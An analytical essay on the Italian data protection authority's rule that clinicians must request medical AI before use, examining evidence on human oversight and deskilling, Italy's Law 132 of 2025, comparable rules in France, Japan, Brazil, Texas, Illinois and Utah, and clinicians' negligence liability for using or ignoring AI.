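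Requiring a clinician's request does not ensure that she forms her own judgement before seeing the AI's result. A radiologist can click "analyse" the moment she opens a file, read the result, and only then look at the image. A doctor who types her patient's symptoms into a chatbot has collected some facts, but she may be asking because she has no diagnosis in mind. A hospital could instead run its software without a request and hide each result until the radiologist has entered her own reading. That would break the rule, but it would probably produce more independent judgement than following it.

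### Advice that users must ask for

The closest experimental test of the rule's logic is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. They studied *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick, habitual thinking and push people to reason about a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical work and gives examples including checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

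Buçinca and colleagues recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. One design showed the suggestion only if the participant asked for it. Another made participants decide first and then let them change their answer, and a third made them wait before the suggestion appeared. The researchers compared these designs with ones that showed the suggestion immediately, along with an explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty.

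The forcing designs reduced *overreliance*, meaning agreement with the AI when it was wrong, significantly more than explanations did. This supports the Garante's approach, because making people ask for the AI's advice belongs to a family of designs that lead them to accept fewer errors. A rule that requires only explanations would probably reduce overreliance less.

Still, the main result is for the three designs combined and does not isolate the effect of having to ask. People can also avoid overreliance by never opening the advice, but they then miss its correct answers too. This is a serious possibility in a clinic, since the family doctors in Montreal who had to click for a drug review saw only about 7 per cent of the problems they could have seen. The participants were also lay people choosing between rice and cauliflower, with no patients waiting and no professional training to rely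 on.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* notes that users often find the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A hospital that introduces such a step can expect complaints. Suppliers will also have a commercial reason to make requesting as easy as possible, which would remove most of the effort that might have made clinicians think.

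The benefit also went disproportionately to participants with a high *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If clinicians are similar, having to ask for AI would least help those who aren't already inclined to check its output, who are the ones a patient should worry about.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Clinicians can accept too little of what AI suggests, as well as too much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which some doctors could use a language model and others had only the usual reference sources. The figures given here appear in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per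 cent, a difference that chance could explain. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Doctors would apparently have done much better if they had simply adopted the model's answers. They may have seen good answers and rejected them, but some may hardly have used the model, or may have asked it poorer questions than the researchers did. Whatever the reason, leaving doctors to decide whether and how to ask wasted most of what the tool could offer. Models have improved a great deal since.

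A clinician who checks an AI program's answers carefully can still make diagnosis less accurate overall. Suppose the program is right in 95 of 100 cases. The clinician corrects 4 of its 5 errors, but also replaces 6 of its 95 right answers with wrong ones. Her patients end up with 93 correct diagnoses, two fewer than if she had accepted every answer. Having overruled the program ten times, she would count as an attentive overseer by any ordinary standard. To know whether her oversight helps, the hospital has to find out later who was right each time she overruled the program, and count both the errors she corrected and the right answers she rejected.

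This does not mean hospitals should remove the clinician. She may have information the program lacks, and written cases leave out the examination, the conversation with the patient and any changes in the patient's story.

### Whether asking protects skill

Oversight also depends on the clinician's ability to do the job without AI, and she may lose that skill if she stops practising it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and in the three months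 after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 patients examined before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 examined after. Adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding one were about 30 per cent lower in the later group (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The patients in the later period may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when working without AI, which would be easier to reverse. Other centres need to confirm the result, ideally by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more.

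The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that using AI only on request would prevent such a decline, even though clinicians would still handle many cases alone. After the centres introduced AI, the date of the examination determined whether a patient had it, so the same doctors alternated between working with it and without it. Detection fell in the examinations without AI, so if the decline was real, handling some cases alone did not prevent it.

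How a clinician uses the request probably affects her skill more than how often she makes it. If she studies every image fully and then asks for a second reading, she practises as much as before. But if she asks whenever a case is hard, she loses practice on the cases where her patients most need her skill and keeps it only on the easy ones. A trainee who asks from her first week may never acquire the skill. None of the experiments described here has tested use on request long enough to tell.

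### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm. An agency can justify a flawed system by pointing to the person in charge of checking it, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier shift the blame for mistakes to that person.

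Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the agency's case. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, similarly warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

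One objection to the express-request rule is that a hospital could buy a program that nobody has tested on its own patients, put a button beside every image, and answer each complaint by producing a record that the clinician clicked it. The clinician would then be legitimising the hospital's choice.

One reply is that poor oversight calls for better design. The food experiment shows that changes to a screen can reduce overreliance, so human failure is at least partly a result of the tools people are given. Article 14 takes this approach by requiring the manufacturer to design for oversight from the start. A second reply is that medical AI differs from the government algorithms Green was writing about. He thinks agencies should not use many of those algorithms at all, whereas some medical AI, including the Swedish breast-screening software, has strong trial evidence behind it. Abandoning such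 software because radiologists oversee it imperfectly would hurt patients.

Both replies are sound, but neither provides the evidence Green demands. Somebody still has to check that better design worked, and trial results for the software in Sweden do not show that radiologists in Palermo will notice its mistakes. A hospital could gather this evidence at modest cost. Before it starts using a program, it could give its own radiologists old scans with known diagnoses, include some wrong AI readings, and count how many of those they accept. The count would show how often they miss AI errors, which a log of requests does not record.

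### Alternatives to the request

A hospital that wants clinicians to check the AI can require them to record their own reading before they see the AI's. This ensures an independent reading, which a request alone only makes possible, and keeps clinicians in practice. The system stores the first and final readings, so it automatically records any disagreement. *Who Goes First?* suggests that reading first also makes clinicians somewhat resistant to good advice. The requirement would defeat the purpose of software that issues stroke alerts, where minutes count, or sorts thousands of mammograms.

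A second reader offers a check that does not depend on one person's attention. The AI Act requires a similar check for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, but not for medical diagnosis. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a biometric match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

A second reader helps much only if she works independently. Suppose the program overlooks a tumour that one radiologist, working from the image alone, would miss 20 per cent of the time. Two radiologists working independently would both miss it 4 per cent of the time, or somewhat more often in practice, because faint tumours are hard for everyone to see. If both have already seen the program's all-clear, much of that advantage disappears. Second readers are also expensive, and the Swedish trial saved much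 of its radiologists' work by dropping most second readings.

Audits cost less because they cover only a sample. If clinicians wrongly accept an AI result in 2 per cent of cases, a random sample of 150 cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those errors, while a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance. An audit comes too late to help most of the patients whose cases it reviews, but it can show whether one radiologist accepts every AI result, whether the program fails on a certain scanner, and whether overrides do more good than harm. Article 26 will require hospitals to monitor how their systems perform, which gives audits a legal basis.

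The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for reviewing some cases. Interval cancers can be diagnosed long after that, and a hospital that had already deleted its logs could not find out what the program reported or whether the radiologist overruled it. Hospitals that want to learn from such cases need to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

A hospital can combine these checks with an express request. For example, it could keep the "analyse" button inactive until the radiologist has entered a provisional finding, and ask her for a brief reason if her final report differs from both that finding and the AI's. The AI would still run only at her request, as the Garante wants, and she would form her own opinion first.

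## Laws that reserve the decision instead of the request

Two years after the Garante published its guidance, Italy's Parliament passed a law on AI, Law 132 of 2025, that reserves medical decisions to doctors but does not require anyone to expressly request AI before it is used. France, Japan, Brazil, Texas and Illinois have also adopted rules on AI in healthcare, and most of their requirements apply after the software has produced a result.

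### Three points at which a clinician can act

A law can require a clinician to request the AI before it runs, approve its output before anyone acts on it, or audit its work afterwards, and each requirement catches different mistakes.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a tumour. It flags 16 of the tumours, misses 4, and also flags 50 healthy patients, so it makes 54 errors.

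A radiologist who has to request each reading can keep the program from reading images it should not process. She might decline because the patient is a child and the manufacturer trained the program on adults, or because the X-ray only has to show whether a feeding tube is in the right place. She cannot catch any of the 54 errors at that point, because the program has not made them yet.

A doctor who has to approve each flag can catch the 50 false ones before a healthy patient has a biopsy. She will find the 4 missed tumours only if she also has to read the images that the program cleared, because it proposed nothing for her to approve in those cases. A duty to approve what AI proposes therefore protects patients from unnecessary treatment better than from missed illness. It also does not limit the use of patients' data, which the program has already processed by the time the doctor decides.

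An auditor can find missed tumours by sampling the cleared images as well as the flagged ones, but a small sample will probably include none. A random 100 of the 1,000 images has about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four missed tumours. Even if the audit finds one, the patient may already have gone months without treatment.

The 2023 guidance includes both the rule that a clinician must expressly request the use of AI and the Council of State's principle of non-exclusivity. Law 132 drops the request rule but keeps a version of non-exclusivity.

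### What Article 7 reserves to doctors

Article 7(5) of the law, officially published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), describes AI systems in healthcare as "a support" in prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy. Under the article, these systems leave the decision unaffected, and it "always rests with those who practise the medical profession".

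The Italian phrase is *esercenti la professione medica*, which in ordinary legal usage means doctors. The Garante let nurses and other health professionals make the request too. If a nurse photographs a leg ulcer, asks an AI program to assess it, and changes the dressing on the program's advice, her request is proper under the guidance. But if choosing a dressing is a "choice of therapy", Article 7 appears to leave it to a doctor, even though nurses choose dressings every day without AI.

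The better reading relies on the words "leave unaffected". AI does not change who decides, so a nurse keeps the decisions that were already hers and a doctor keeps the rest. Otherwise a nurse would lose the power to choose a dressing because she had consulted a program first, which would be odd. The word "always" counts against this reading, and a patient's lawyer could use it. The doctors' federation, FNOMCeO, seems to prefer the narrower view. *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), its circular telling local medical boards about the law, refers to Article 7 as "Atto medico", or "medical act", although the article's official title is broader and concerns the use of AI in healthcare and disability.

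FNOMCeO also represents dentists, and it sent the circular to the heads of their local commissions. Dentistry is a separate profession in Italy, so a literal reading of Article 7 would exclude a dentist who uses AI to look for decay, though Parliament is very unlikely to have intended this.

Article 7 also leaves "decision" undefined. The Council of State's principle requires a person who is able to refute the machine, but Article 7 requires only that a doctor make the decision. A doctor who accepts 200 AI readings in an hour has formally made 200 decisions. The article does not guarantee her time to check them or information from outside the program, and it sets no penalty for a hospital that provides neither.

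The sentence in Article 7 may not cover some of the most important decisions. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software's score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram. An Italian hospital that did the same could argue that the score only divides work among staff and that a doctor still makes every diagnosis. That is probably right as long as a doctor reads every image. If software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms without a doctor reading them, it would be deciding that those women did not need further tests, and it would be hard to comply with Article 7.

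Article 7(2) also prohibits AI from selecting patients or restricting their access to care "according to discriminatory criteria". It does not prohibit AI from ranking patients by other criteria, so a hospital could use software to propose the order of a waiting list if a doctor decided the final order.

Article 7(6) requires AI systems and their data to be reliable, and to be periodically checked and updated to reduce errors. This is the closest the article comes to requiring an audit, but the checks cover the system, not how clinicians use its results. The article also does not specify who must carry out the checks or how often.

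### What patients have a right to know

Article 7(3) gives patients the right to be informed that AI is used. The one-sentence provision does not specify who must inform them, when, or in how much detail.

Two other articles help to interpret it. Article 4(3) requires information about AI and personal data to be clear and simple, so that people can know the risks and their right to object to the processing. A patient can use that right only if he gets the information before the software reads his scan. Article 8(2) lets researchers who reuse health data inform people through a general notice on a website. Parliament did not give hospitals the same option for care, which suggests that it expected them to inform patients more individually, although its silence is weak evidence.

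An express request would make this duty easier to fulfil. A doctor can tell the patient in person before requesting an AI reading. If the software runs on every scan as it arrives, the hospital has to tell everyone in advance, perhaps in the appointment letter, which few patients will read closely.

The law's general principles require permission in one case, when a child under 14 accesses AI technologies. Article 4(4) requires a parent's consent for that access and for the data processing that follows. The more natural reading is that this covers only children who use AI themselves, such as a child who types symptoms into a chatbot. A broader reading could cover a hospital that runs AI on a ten-year-old's X-ray, but that child has not "accessed" anything.

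### Whether the request rule survives

A hospital that runs AI on every scan and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist complies with Article 7 but departs from the Garante's guidance. It could argue that Parliament settled the matter when it legislated on AI in healthcare two years after the guidance and chose to protect the decision without adopting the request rule. Under Article 3(5), the law also creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which lets a clinician decline to use a system but does not require her to request it.

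These arguments show that Law 132 did not make the request rule a statutory duty, but not that it abolished the rule. The Garante wrote its guidance as the data protection authority, and Article 4(2) of the law confirms that AI must process personal data lawfully and in keeping with the purposes for which they were collected. Parliament also did not authorise hospitals to run AI automatically. The rule therefore has about as much force as it had in 2023, though a hospital that ignores it can now point to a statute that reserves the decision to clinicians instead of the request, which would probably help it in court.

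### A platform of non-binding suggestions

Article 10 of Law 132 gives the AGENAS platform a legal basis by adding an Article 12-bis to a 2012 decree-law on digital services. So far, doctors start the platform's AI by typing a question. The platform supports care and gives "non-binding suggestions" to health professionals for taking charge of their patients and to doctors for their daily clinical practice. It also helps members of the public get access to the services of the *Case della comunità*, Italy's community health centres.

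"Non-binding" describes the status of the answer, regardless of how the process begins. A suggestion that appears on a family doctor's screen every morning without her asking is as non-binding as one she requested. Parliament also named health professionals and doctors separately here, which is further evidence that "the medical profession" in Article 7 means doctors.

The service for the public fits the Garante's rule worst. Suppose a woman with a persistent cough asks the platform where to go, and it directs her to a clinic for lung disease. The platform has processed information about her health, arguably for the purposes of care, without a request from a health professional. If the rule applied, the service could not operate unless a professional requested its use. AGENAS could avoid the problem by limiting the service to opening hours, addresses and bookings, but a useful guide to health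 services needs some information about what is wrong with the user.

Article 12-bis leaves most of the detail to later measures, any of which could bring the request rule back. The health minister is to issue decrees on AI that supports the purposes of the electronic health record, specifying who may use it and in what way. The words "in what way" are broad enough to include a requirement that a professional ask first. AGENAS still has to issue its measure, and can do so only after the Garante gives its opinion. Article 12-bis does not list the Garante among the bodies the minister consults on the decrees, although the GDPR separately requires governments to consult the data protection authority on rules of this kind. No ministerial decree appears to have restored the request rule so far.

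The platform may receive only "strictly necessary" data. The Garante could rely on that limit in its opinion on the AGENAS measure. If a doctor has not asked about a patient, it is hard to explain why the platform strictly needs that patient's records that day. AGENAS could answer that the platform cannot warn a doctor that a patient is getting worse unless it already has the data.

### The decree of October 2026

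Parliament had also instructed the government to adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The resulting Legislative Decree 179 of 2026 took effect on 23 October and does not seem to restore the request rule. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a legal commentary, lists training, employment law and intellectual property as the areas where the decree adds substantive protections. Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) singles out continuing medical education as the change for health workers.

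Under the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, the draft that preceded the decree, health professionals' courses would cover how AI works, its limits, the law, and the ethical responsibilities of using it. The national commission on continuing education would have six months to decide what share of each professional's compulsory training to devote to AI. Training helps clinicians know a system's limits, but the Pakistani trial suggests that training alone will not make them reliable overseers.

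The draft protected employees more carefully than Article 7 protects patients. It required employers to reserve decisions on hiring, discipline and dismissal to a person with "effective and autonomous" power. Workers could demand an intelligible explanation of a decision, including how far AI had influenced it and the main parameters involved. A dismissal based solely on automated processing would be void. Article 7 does not similarly define a real decision, give patients a right to an explanation of the AI's influence, or specify what happens if software decides alone. The GDPR may give patients some of these protections, which the draft set out for employees in a single article.

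Another provision of the draft allowed the fair fee of a professional who uses AI to vary with the system's risk class under the AI Act, and left the details to later decrees. If the provision applied to doctors, it could create the kind of incentive that the Garante warned about.

According to Studio Cataldi, the draft decree also makes the national cybersecurity agency the general market surveillance authority for AI, while the Garante supervises fields such as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. When an AI system is part of a regulated product, as diagnostic software usually is, the agency would work with the authorities that already police product safety. The Garante, the authority most interested in the clinician's request, therefore keeps its GDPR powers over patients' data but will not normally check whether a diagnostic program meets the AI Act's requirements on human oversight.

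### Rules in other countries

France comes closest to recognising a clinician's choice to use AI. Article L. 4001-3 of its public health code, added by the 2021 bioethics law, applies to a health professional "who decides to use" a medical device whose algorithm learned from large amounts of data. The professional must ensure that the patient has been told about its use and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. Because the article covers only algorithms that learned from data, it usefully excludes simple tables of drug interactions. The Garante's wording does not clearly exclude them.

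The French article assumes that somebody decides to use AI, but it does not prohibit AI from running automatically. Its second paragraph entitles the professionals concerned to be told that the processing is taking place and to have access to the data and results. A radiologist who had requested the reading herself would not need to be told, so the legislature evidently expected that AI would sometimes start without a request from the professional who has to deal with the result.

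A December 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry interprets Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which reserves medical practice to doctors. Under the notice, a doctor who uses an AI program for diagnosis or treatment is still the one practising medicine and bears final responsibility for the judgement. The notice sets no penalties, but the Act makes it a crime to practise medicine without a licence. That provision is aimed at people who would offer AI diagnosis with no doctor involved, and it hardly affects a licensed doctor who accepts whatever the program suggests.

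A resolution from Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine treats AI as support and leaves the final decision to the doctor. The Council regulates doctors, not software companies, so the sanctions fall on the doctor even if the hospital chose the program.

Texas imposes a more concrete duty. Senate Bill 1188, a 2025 statute on health records, allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnosis if she acts within her licence and reviews the records created with AI according to the state medical board's standards. She must also tell her patients that she uses it. Unlike "final responsibility", an inspector can check whether she reviewed a record, though a quick glance and a careful review may look the same afterwards.

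Illinois's 2025 act covers only therapy and counselling. It prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. Before using AI to help with a session that is recorded or transcribed, a therapist must inform the client in writing and obtain consent. The Garante also wanted a condition to be met before the AI runs, but in Illinois the client must agree.

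| Rule | Who must act | What they must do, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 7 | Doctor | Make the decision, before it affects the patient | None in the article |
| France, Article L. 4001-3 | Health professional who decides to use AI | Ensure that the patient knows about the AI and, where relevant, its interpretation | None in the article |
| Japan, 2018 notice | Doctor | Make the final judgement, before treatment | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ¥1 million, or both, for unlicensed practice |
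| Brazil, medical council's resolution | Doctor | Make the final decision, before it affects the patient | Professional discipline, up to loss of the licence |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | Practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis | Review the AI-created records and tell the patient | Civil penalties from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |
| Illinois, 2025 therapy act | Licensed therapist | Obtain consent before AI is used on a recorded session, and approve AI treatment plans before using them | Up to $10,000 per violation |

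None of these rules requires a health professional to ask for AI before it processes a patient's data, and the Garante appears to be the only regulator that has called for this. This is probably because the other rules mainly govern who may practise medicine and what patients should know. A medical regulator has little reason to object to an AI reading that nobody uses, but a data protection authority regards producing that reading as a use of the patient's data.

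### Utah's prescriptions without a doctor

Utah is testing the opposite of the Garante's design in two pilots. A patient starts the AI, and doctors withdraw from individual decisions as the software builds a track record.

The pilots depend on what the state calls regulatory mitigation, a temporary agreement that relaxes existing rules for one AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant this relief only if the agency that regulates the field joins the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also stresses that an agreement does not mean the state endorses the technology.

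The earlier pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, under a 12-month agreement that the state's Division of Professional Licensing also joined. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician originally wrote for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI renews prescriptions on its own, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10 per cent.

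On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot. They argued that a refill is itself a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and any new drug interactions. They warned that patients who keep refilling without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that nobody had consulted them. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, another law firm's account, reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

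The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointing out that the AI must pass unclear cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review. This reverses the Garante's rule, because in Utah the AI comes first and someone has to ask for the doctor. A pharmacist who notices a dangerous combination of drugs may well ask, but a patient whose dose has slowly become wrong probably won't know to.

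The incidents reported so far ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to Hooper Lundy. That is reassuring about sudden harm but does not resolve the board's main worry, because a patient on a second-best drug for three years may never appear in an incident report. Hooper Lundy also expects similar disputes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have similar programmes. Texas could therefore end up relaxing, for some products, the duty of review it imposes on practitioners in general.

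The second pilot goes further because the AI writes the first prescription. Nolla Health, a Utah company, announced the pilot on 5 October 2026, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is already prescribing for some patients. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. Adults with acne verify their identity, consent, complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with their phone. In 10 to 15 minutes they receive a treatment plan and, if the AI determines that one is appropriate, a prescription.

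ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages:

| Stage | What physicians do | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Approval |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Full audit |
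| Rest of the pilot | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Sample audit |

To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Even if the first stage began on the day of the announcement, the minimum periods mean the third could not start before the last days of December.

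In Italy, the first stage might satisfy Article 7 of Law 132, because doctors make the final decision on every prescription. It would not satisfy the 2023 guidance, because the patient starts the AI. From the second stage, the service would also conflict with Article 7, because a patient could use a cream for a week before a doctor considered whether she should. It would probably also involve solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

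Utah's approach has an advantage over a fixed rule because the state stops requiring a doctor's approval only after measuring how often doctors disagree with the AI. The Garante requires a request however well or badly a program performs. Acne is also a sensible place to start. The company calls it well understood and low risk, and people who can't get a dermatologist's appointment for months are worse off for the delay.

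The safety targets are weaker than they look. The two physicians work independently, but they review a prescription that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may come from having seen its answer, as in the experiments on who reads first. A better test would have the physicians use the questionnaire and photographs to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

If 100 patients are treated without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 500 such patients it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Serious reactions to acne creams are much rarer than that, so an AI could easily pass this target and still make an uncommon but important mistake, such as prescribing a cream that is unsuitable in pregnancy.

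The 95 per cent target allows many disputed prescriptions. If physicians disagreed with exactly 5 per cent of the AI's prescriptions, they would stop 5 of the first 100 before the patients received them. In the second stage, 25 of 500 patients would receive a prescription that a physician would have rejected, and would learn of it up to a week later. In the third stage, if the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician would have rejected about 50. The monthly sample would include about 5 of these, and the other 45 patients would hear from a doctor only if they had a side effect, the AI escalated their case, or they thought to ask.

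## When a clinician is at fault for using or ignoring AI

Even where a law reserves the decision to a doctor, courts use negligence law to decide when a wrong decision makes her liable. Negligence law lets a patient claim compensation for harm caused by a professional's carelessness or lack of skill. The Garante wanted specific rules on the clinician's choice "to rely or not" on AI. Italy still seems to have none, so the ordinary negligence rules apply.

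### What a patient has to prove

The patient has to prove four things. The first is that the clinician owed him a *duty* of care, which few radiologists would dispute once they have agreed to read a scan. The second is that she *breached* that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a competent professional would have done in the same situation. The third and fourth are that he suffered *harm*, such as a shorter life or an unnecessary operation, and that the breach *caused* it.

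Most arguments about medical AI concern whether the clinician breached the standard of care. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts ask what a reasonable and prudent physician would have done, considering the doctor's specialty, training, setting and resources. Under that standard, a judge would not blame a doctor in a small hospital for failing to use software that only the university hospital owns.

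A missed diagnosis is not in itself a breach. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes an understandable failure to see an abnormality from a negligent one, and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to explain the difference to a jury. Once someone has pointed out a tumour on an X-ray, lay people can see it too, and hindsight bias leads them to wonder how a trained radiologist could have missed it. AI probably strengthens this bias when a program flagged the tumour before the radiologist signed her report.

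### One chest scan, several outcomes

Suppose a 60-year-old man with a cough has a chest CT scan. An early cancer shows up as a small spot next to a blood vessel. The hospital owns software that looks for such spots, but under the Garante's rule it runs the software only when a radiologist asks.

| What the radiologist does | Harm | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Does not request AI, and misses the cancer | Late treatment | A competent radiologist would have seen the spot unaided, or would have requested AI and found it that way |
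| Requests AI, which flags the cancer, and follows it | None from the reading | No claim |
| Requests AI, which flags the cancer, and rejects the flag | Late treatment | A competent radiologist would not have dismissed the flag |
| Requests AI, which misses the cancer, and accepts the all-clear | Late treatment | A competent radiologist would have seen the spot despite the all-clear |
| Requests AI, which misses the cancer, and orders more tests anyway | None | No claim |

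Whenever treatment came late, he must also prove that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

If the radiologist never requested AI, the patient's simplest argument is that the spot was plain to see, as in any other case of a missed tumour. If the spot was so faint that a competent radiologist could have missed it, he must instead argue that the radiologist should have requested AI, and causation becomes difficult to prove. Suppose the program finds 80 per cent of such spots, competent radiologists act on 90 per cent of correct flags, and earlier treatment would have cured 65 per cent of patients like him. The chance that a request would have led to a cure is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about 47 per cent. Italian civil courts ask whether the breach more probably than not caused the harm, so on these figures he would narrowly lose.

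A court may not multiply the figures like this, and Italian courts can also compensate a patient for losing a real chance of a better outcome. The patient can improve his case by having someone run the program on the old scan. If it flags the spot, the first figure rises from 80 per cent to nearly 100, and the chance of a cure to about 58 per cent. The test is fair only if it uses the software version the hospital had at the time. Civinini (2026), in *L'utilizzo dell'IA da parte dell'esperto giudiziario*, would allow a court expert to use AI if the system complies with EU law on medical devices and AI, and if the expert tells the parties beforehand and explains in the report how he checked the results.

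A radiologist who rejected a correct flag is in a worse position, because the program's finding is known. She may still have acted competently. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, most flags were false when the program read every scan, so a good radiologist would reject most of them. When doctors chose the patients, most flags were true. A request rule can therefore make rejecting a flag harder to defend.

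If an AI program misses a spot on a scan and the radiologist accepts its result, the program's mistake does not excuse her, because the hospital relied on her to read the scan herself. But if the spot was too faint for a competent radiologist to see, she has not breached her duty, and any fault lies with the hospital or the manufacturer. If she never opened the image, she clearly breached her duty, but the patient must still show that looking would have revealed the spot.

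If the spot is instead a harmless scar, a radiologist who follows a false flag or rejects a correct all-clear may send the man for a biopsy in which the needle collapses his lung. The man would have to prove that a competent radiologist would not have recommended the biopsy, which is hard if the spot looked at all doubtful.

Courts rarely hear about a doctor who was right to overrule an AI program, because her patient has nothing to sue for. If she overrules it 100 times a year and is right 95 times, only the other five decisions can lead to a lawsuit. The 95 correct decisions can help her defense only if the hospital recorded them.

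### The analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen

This way of working through a clinician's options comes from *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, *JAMA*, 2019). Its example is the dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer. The AI may or may not recommend the standard dose, its advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it, which gives eight combinations. In four of them the patient is not harmed. In two others she is harmed although the doctor gave standard care, which normally protects him from liability.

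The doctor risks liability in the remaining two cases. As HealthExec summarises them, he either rejects AI advice to give standard care or follows AI advice to depart from it, and the patient is harmed. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way for a doctor to use AI was to confirm what he already intended to do. In passages that AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes, they also point out that an AI that is better than doctors must sometimes disagree with them, so patients lose most of the benefit if doctors use it only for confirmation.

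The analysis needs some adjustment for diagnosis, because standard care prescribes how to read a scan but not what to conclude from it. It applies most directly to the care that follows the reading. For example, guidelines recommend follow-up scans for lung nodules based on their size and the patient's risk. A radiologist who skips a recommended scan because the AI rated a nodule harmless is following AI advice to depart from standard care, which is one of the two dangerous combinations.

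In October 2025, Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI for confirmation was still safest "for now". But she thought jurors might come to regard following AI as the reasonable choice even when its advice departs from the traditional standard of care. Civinini, writing about Italy, considers a 2024 book chapter by the same three authors the most effective account of the liability questions because it shows how much depends on the standard of care.

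### When not asking becomes negligent

Three authors writing in *JAMA* expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice. Liability for never consulting AI would presumably come later still. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, describes failing to use AI as "not yet negligent", because using it is not yet customary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports a growing argument that failing to use a tool will become negligent once the tool is accurate and common enough, and warns that doctors may then feel pressured to defer to it against their own judgement.

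The change may come quickly. Berlin's study of malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the time between when an imaging technology was introduced and the first lawsuit over its use fell from more than 10 years for ultrasound to 8 for CT and 4 for MRI.

Existing Italian law can accommodate a claim that a clinician was at fault for not using AI. Civinini writes that an injury may result from not using AI when the best available science makes it part of the standard of care. The Court of Cassation's criminal judgment 15786 of 2023, cited in *La medicina difensiva al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), defines diagnostic error to include both misreading symptoms and failing to order the checks that a correct diagnosis requires. If AI readings became one of those checks, omitting one would be the same kind of error as failing to order a required blood test.

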